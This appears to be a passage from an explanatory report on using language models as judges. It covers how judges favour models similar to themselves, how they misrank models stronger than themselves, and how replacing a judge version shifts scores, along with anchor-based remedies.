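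To measure this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, needed a definition of similarity that doesn't simply reflect accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions, even if their mistakes are unrelated. The basic formula for similarity therefore subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

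$$k = \frac{c_{\text{observed}} - c_{\text{expected}}}{1 - c_{\text{expected}}}$$

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, $k$ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The researchers' version also accounts for whether two models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

Nine judges marked 39 models' written answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, and multiple-choice versions of the same questions measured the models' true ability. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time. On the multiple-choice versions, Qwen2.5-7B scored only 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

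All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. This is partly because better models tend to resemble good judges, but the correlations between similarity and score were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. So if a developer replaces a model with one more like the judge, the score can rise without any real improvement.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a newer judge may not help. Similarity can also limit what a model learns from another model's labels. When the researchers trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved more if their mistakes had initially differed from those of the smaller models.

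### Judging a model that is better than the judge

A judge chosen when it was the best model available will eventually have to grade better models. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the judge can then rank models in the exact reverse of their true order.

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge marks each answer by comparing it with its own. The judge would get 80 of them right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more:

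| | True score | Answers that match the judge's | Answers the judge marks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 | 5 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 | 15 |

If the better models get everything right that the judge does, the judge marks them wrong only where they have corrected its mistakes, so the better model loses more marks. The ranking reverses completely only under this condition, which is rarely exactly true. In a more realistic test, Llama-3-70B's answers were used as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed, even though Llama-3-70B was right 79% of the time.

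A judge can agree closely with the true marks and still rank models in the wrong order. If it agrees with them 90% of the time, it could overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. In the worst case, it can reliably rank only models that are more than 20 points apart, and leading models often differ by just a few points.

One remedy is to correct the judge's average using a small number of human marks. Suppose the judge marks 85% of a model's 10,000 answers as correct. On 200 other answers that people have also checked, the judge marks 84% as correct and the people mark 90%. The corrected estimate is 85% plus the six-point difference, or 91%. This removes the bias on average, but the correction is uncertain because it comes from only 200 answers.

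Dorner and colleagues show how much human work the judge can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the true marks, then even an unlimited supply of the judge's marks makes each human mark worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2}$$

human marks. They prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 when the judge's marks are correct no more often than the model's answers are (and at least half the time). The limit is then 2, so 1,000 human marks plus the judge are worth at most 2,000 human marks alone. The benefit can be much smaller. For model B in the example, the judge's marks are almost unrelated to the true ones, and the limit is about 1.01.

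In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot responses, the benefit with right-or-wrong marks stayed below a factor of two unless a leading model was judging a far weaker one. Letting the judge express uncertainty increased the benefit, but not beyond a factor of two for the strongest models.

The proof does not apply to tasks that are much easier to judge than to do, such as writing a program that can be checked by running its tests. It also covers only what it takes to measure a model accurately, not what it takes to improve one. A judge too weak to rank new models may still help train them, as Setlur and colleagues found with step graders based on weaker models.

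### Replacing a judge without losing the old scores

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether replacing a weak judge with a newer model reliably improves the judgements. It compared Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and successive releases of MiniMax's models, on four datasets. Accuracy clearly improved only between the smallest Qwen3 model and the 4-billion-parameter one. Stronger judges were less biased towards long responses and towards responses in a particular position, but the biases did not disappear.

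Even an accurate new judge can break the comparison with old scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, adapted from submissions to machine-learning conferences. They distinguish three kinds of change. Suppose the old judge gave three proposals scores of 5, 6 and 7:

- If the new judge gives them 6, 7 and 8, it is more lenient, and subtracting 1 makes the scores comparable.
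- If it gives them 7, 6 and 8, the order has changed, so no conversion will recover the old scores and the developer has to score the old proposals again.
- If it gives them 7, 7 and 7, it has stopped distinguishing between them and shouldn't be used for this task.

All three replacements changed which proposals came out on top:

| Replacement | Change in average score, in standard deviations | Share of the top 30% that changed | Share of pairs tied |
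|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

Some of this turnover would have happened without a new version, because the judges' scores vary slightly between runs. But the new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, so its scores were no longer informative. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and the defects it listed separated good proposals from flawed ones. Rewording the instructions restored some of the variation in its scores, and the model could still distinguish good code from bad. A developer who looked only at the average score would have missed the failure.

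Zhang and Yang also tested whether the versions disagreed because they knew different things. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal barely reduced the disagreement. A single formula for converting old scores to new ones could correct the average, but it accounted for less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

A judge can also change without the developer choosing it, because a company that provides a judge online can update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) suggests keeping a fixed set of examples with human scores, called anchors, and regularly having the judge rescore some of them. Because the anchors stay the same, a change in the judge's scores for them means the judge has changed. If only the scores for new responses change, the model being judged has probably changed.

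Benchmarks can use anchors to keep scores comparable as new models arrive. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, compares every new model's translations with those of the same 20 anchors on 70 prompts. Unlike a chess rating, a model's score doesn't depend on which other models have entered. It depends on the judge, its instructions and its settings, so changing any of them starts a new series of scores. Each model needs 1,400 comparisons. Moving 50 models to a new judge would take 70,000, plus about 14,000 to compare the anchors with one another again, and is possible only if somebody has saved the old translations.

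Anchors also need to resemble the responses the judge currently grades. The new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than its predecessor on the anchors Zhang and Yang had chosen, but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals. As models improve, old anchors contain fewer examples of the mistakes that matter now. Developers can keep the old anchors for continuity and add newer responses, but people will have to score the additions. Stronger models' mistakes may be harder for people to spot too.
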